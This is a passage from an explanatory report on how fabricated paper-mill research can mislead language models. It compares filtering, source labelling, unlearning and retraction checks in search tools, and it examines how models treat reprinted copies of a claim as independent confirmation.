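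| False-positive rate | Fabricated papers removed | Genuine papers removed | Fabricated share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 8,700 of 10,000 | 8,910 of 990,000 | 0.13% |
| 4.4% | 8,700 of 10,000 | 43,560 of 990,000 | 0.14% |

At either rate, the filter removes most of the fabricated papers. It also deletes about one genuine paper for each fabricated one at the lower rate, and about five at the higher rate. Both rates come from cancer research, and nobody has measured them for papers about AI.

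The losses would fall unevenly, because the cancer classifier flags papers from China and Iran far more often than American ones. Suppose the million papers include 200,000 genuine ones from China, and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of those (a rate invented for this example) but only 0.9% of genuine papers from elsewhere. It would then delete 40,000 genuine Chinese papers and about 7,100 others, so 85% of the genuine papers lost would be from China.

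Honest authors who write in a second language or work in fields that mills favour, such as gastric cancer, would also be at risk. A model trained on the remaining papers would learn less about the patients and treatments that Chinese and Iranian hospitals study. An editor who sees a flag can ask the author for data, but authors would probably never find out that a developer had deleted their work from a training corpus.

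### Labelling sources during training

A labelled paper stays in the corpus, and the label gives the model information about where the paper came from. *The SMeL Test* points out that models normally train on text without such information, so they have to tell sources apart mostly by style. Style alone won't distinguish a fluent mill paper from a genuine one.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They calculated the loss only on the text, so the model learned to use the domain name without having to predict it. They left the domain names out of the last 10% of training, because a model that had always seen them did badly without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average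 test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

The labels also affected answers. The model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the prompt included the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it included the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But training still worked when the researchers replaced the domain names with meaningless codes, so the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents by source and doesn't depend on the model recognising a trustworthy name.

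Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, labelled text by type of source, kind of content and how long the information was likely to stay valid. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It scored 36.6% with no label in the prompt, 34.8% with a label for opinion on a personal social-media page, and 40.4% with a label for an official FAQ. The model had apparently learned that some kinds of source are more accurate than others. Part of the gain from the FAQ label may come from the format, though, since FAQs and the test both consist of questions and answers. A label for official academic documents raised the score only to 37.9%.

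These labels describe the outlet, which is a serious weakness against paper mills. A mill paper in an ordinary journal would get the same domain name and "academic" label as the genuine papers around it, and these labels might lead the model to rely on it more.

A label based on a classifier's score would at least differ between papers in the same journal, but the closest evidence is discouraging. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match the performance of one trained on 100 billion, while scores for a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. That experiment measured general performance, so a score for suspected fabrication might have a different effect on whether a model learns false claims.

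Labelling has drawbacks too. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the type of text from a short prompt. The program that assigns the labels can also be biased, and the *KoCo* researchers warn that it may misclassify text from under-represented groups. But mislabelling a paper does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because the model can still learn from it.

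### Labels in prompts and labels in training

Clear labels in a prompt helped the larger models in Gracia's study choose the corrected version of a law, but the disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues put in training documents did little to stop models from treating plausible false claims as true. Nobody has fully explained why the results differ.

One likely reason is that a model answering from a prompt has the label, the claim and the question together. In training, the label is only part of the context for predicting the document:

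loss = −ln P(document | label)

The training loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the claim that follows the label. This does not directly reward the model for rejecting the claim later, when a user asks about the subject and no label is present.

Experiments on labelling by place fit this explanation. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without labels for their web address, country and continent. They asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. When the prompt named the place, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted its answer to the country in 24.1% of cases if trained with labels and 21.4% if trained without them, so most of the benefit came from the prompt.

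Another possible reason is that Slocum's models had no chance to learn that documents with disclaimers tend to be wrong. Every document about a false claim supported it, and no other text showed the link between disclaimers and errors. By contrast, the tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used had a small effect on later learning, and this effect grew as the tags became more reliable.

A retraction label might work in the same way if the corpus also contained many later articles that contradict the labelled papers. Real corpora contain few such examples, since peS2o includes no mention of the retraction for most of its retracted papers.

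No one has yet labelled retracted papers consistently throughout pretraining and then asked the model closed-book questions about their findings. Until someone does, deleting a paper known to be fabricated is safer than labelling it.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes finetuning a model on small amounts of fact-checked false claims, marked as false, so that it learns to reject them. Slocum's results suggest that marking a document as false won't be enough, so the training would probably need examples in which the model itself rejects the claim. The proposal also acknowledges that training on health misinformation won't protect a model against political falsehoods. Undetected paper-mill papers would be even harder to address this way, because nobody has fact-checked them.

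### Removing claims from a finished model

When a journal withdraws a paper, it changes a web page and a database entry. The weights of a model already trained on it stay the same, and they contain no separate piece for that paper that a developer could remove. Other articles may also have repeated the claim, as the Cureus article did with bixonimania. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

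The developer can retrain the model without the paper, which is very expensive, or try "unlearning", which means finetuning the model to stop giving certain answers. A common method adjusts the weights to minimise

ln p(answer to forget) − λ ln p(answer to keep)

The first term falls as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. The second penalises the model for losing other knowledge, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

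*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tested unlearning on 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after the papers entered the Dolma training corpus. The researchers wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, used one set for unlearning, and tested the model on both. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the retracted claim and the scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

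| Model | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B before unlearning | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| OLMo-3-7B after the method above | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B before unlearning | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B after the method above | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B after a more aggressive method | 33% | 13% | 51% |

The first method mostly suppressed answers to the questions it was trained on, but the result depended on which questions those were. When the researchers swapped the two sets of questions in the OLMo tests, accuracy on the questions not used for unlearning fell much further, from 88% to 55%. The aggressive method suppressed the claims in both sets but also damaged the model's general knowledge. So unlearning can't yet cleanly remove a retracted finding, and these tests didn't check whether the model still used the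 finding in related tasks.

A developer also has to find out which documents taught the model a false claim. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on invented encyclopaedia articles and compared ways of ranking the articles by how well each one supported a given answer. The hardest test included articles on the right topic from which the researchers had removed the crucial fact. A method that combined text search with the model's internal activity usually beat text search alone. This method needs access to the candidate documents. A developer could therefore use it on its own corpus, but outsiders couldn't trace a commercial model's answer to secret training data.

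### Checks when a model answers

Retrieval is easier to clean up because nobody has to change the model. A search tool can look up each paper's identifier in Crossref's data and discard the paper if a journal has retracted it. According to Crossref, services that collect its records receive the Retraction Watch data automatically.

AI research tools have been slow to use retraction data. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, tested such tools with a breast cancer paper retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's website displayed prominent warnings. SciSpace showed an old copy without one, and when asked about a retraction, its chatbot replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." Consensus gave no warning but linked to the publisher's page. Elicit's summary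 had no warning either, though its copy of the paper carried a watermark. The test covered only one paper, and Consensus has since added retraction data.

A tool can also search for every reference in its answer before showing it to the user, which catches hallucinated references but not fabricated papers.

Having the search program remove a source that fails a check is safer than leaving it in the prompt and relying on the model to ignore it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that on logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. *Beyond Belief* (2026) similarly found that models may act on information they explicitly describe as untrustworthy.

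General warnings in the prompt have mixed effects. In *Beyond Belief*, an instruction to be sceptical helped one model, GPT-OSS-20B, separate genuine items from invented ones better than the other methods did. But even an unrelated message lowered Gemma-2-27B's trust in genuine items more than in invented ones.

### Why ten papers from one mill are not ten pieces of evidence

Ten independent laboratories that each measure the same effect make different mistakes, and averaging their results cancels some of those mistakes out. Ten papers that share a source also share its mistakes. If the errors are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, then k papers are worth

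k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work on combining forecasts. With ρ = 0, ten papers count as ten. With ρ = 0.5 they count as about 1.8, and even a thousand papers would count as slightly less than two. With ρ = 1, they count as one.

The formula assumes that each paper contains a real measurement with some error. If a mill invented its data, its ten papers provide no evidence about the molecule or method, however well they agree, so even counting them as one paper overstates the evidence.

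Language models often treat copies of a claim as confirmation that it is true. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reprints from different outlets.

| Model | Accepted with one report | Accepted with three reprints | Accepted with three reprints and a note that they had one source |
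|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently acted on the note. For the other models, removing the copies before giving them the evidence worked better. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting false claims into real news articles. When they gave phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 10 points for Llama.

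Rewording makes copies harder to detect. A standard text-similarity program found none of the news stories that language models had reworded. A second program, which checked whether a later report introduced new names, recognised most of them. But when the rewrites also included invented details, the language model phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. Metales and colleagues have no solution for sources that promote the same falsehood without copying one another. Paper mills come closest to this case because each paper they produce can have its own wording, authors and made-up numbers.

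Registration numbers can show that several papers come from one clinical trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models use such connections. In each of three medical examples, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the report from a separate trial all ten times. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted a second report from the same trial as independent support five times out of five. An instruction to group reports by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none in each of two later examples, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to a separate trial. Mill papers about laboratory work usually have no registration number to reveal a shared origin.

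Telling a model to count each source once can also make its answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models several reports from each source and measured how far the models' answers were from the exact probability. When the reports from one source made unrelated errors, the instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate in that case, but improved by about as much when each source's reports repeated one another. Using the instruction well therefore requires knowing how closely the reports are related.

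*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes grading search systems on whether the sources they cite trace back to at least two separate origins, such as different experiments or interviews. This would penalise an answer that cites only five reports of one invented hospital incident. But two mill papers with separately invented experiments would pass unless the grader also had evidence linking them to the same mill, such as an authorship advertisement or a suspicious email domain.

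A model can decline to answer if there is too little independent evidence. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims supported by one report, but for only 4% of those supported by three reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" every time if the note identified the reprints as one source. Declining is therefore most useful after a system has grouped its sources correctly.

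A strict rule requiring two independent sources would also withhold correct answers. Without an "unsure" option, the models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, so they could not tell which to withhold. In AI governance, where only a few documents may discuss a new law, the rule would leave many answerable questions unanswered. An exception for primary sources would help, because the text of a law can settle what the law requires without a second document.
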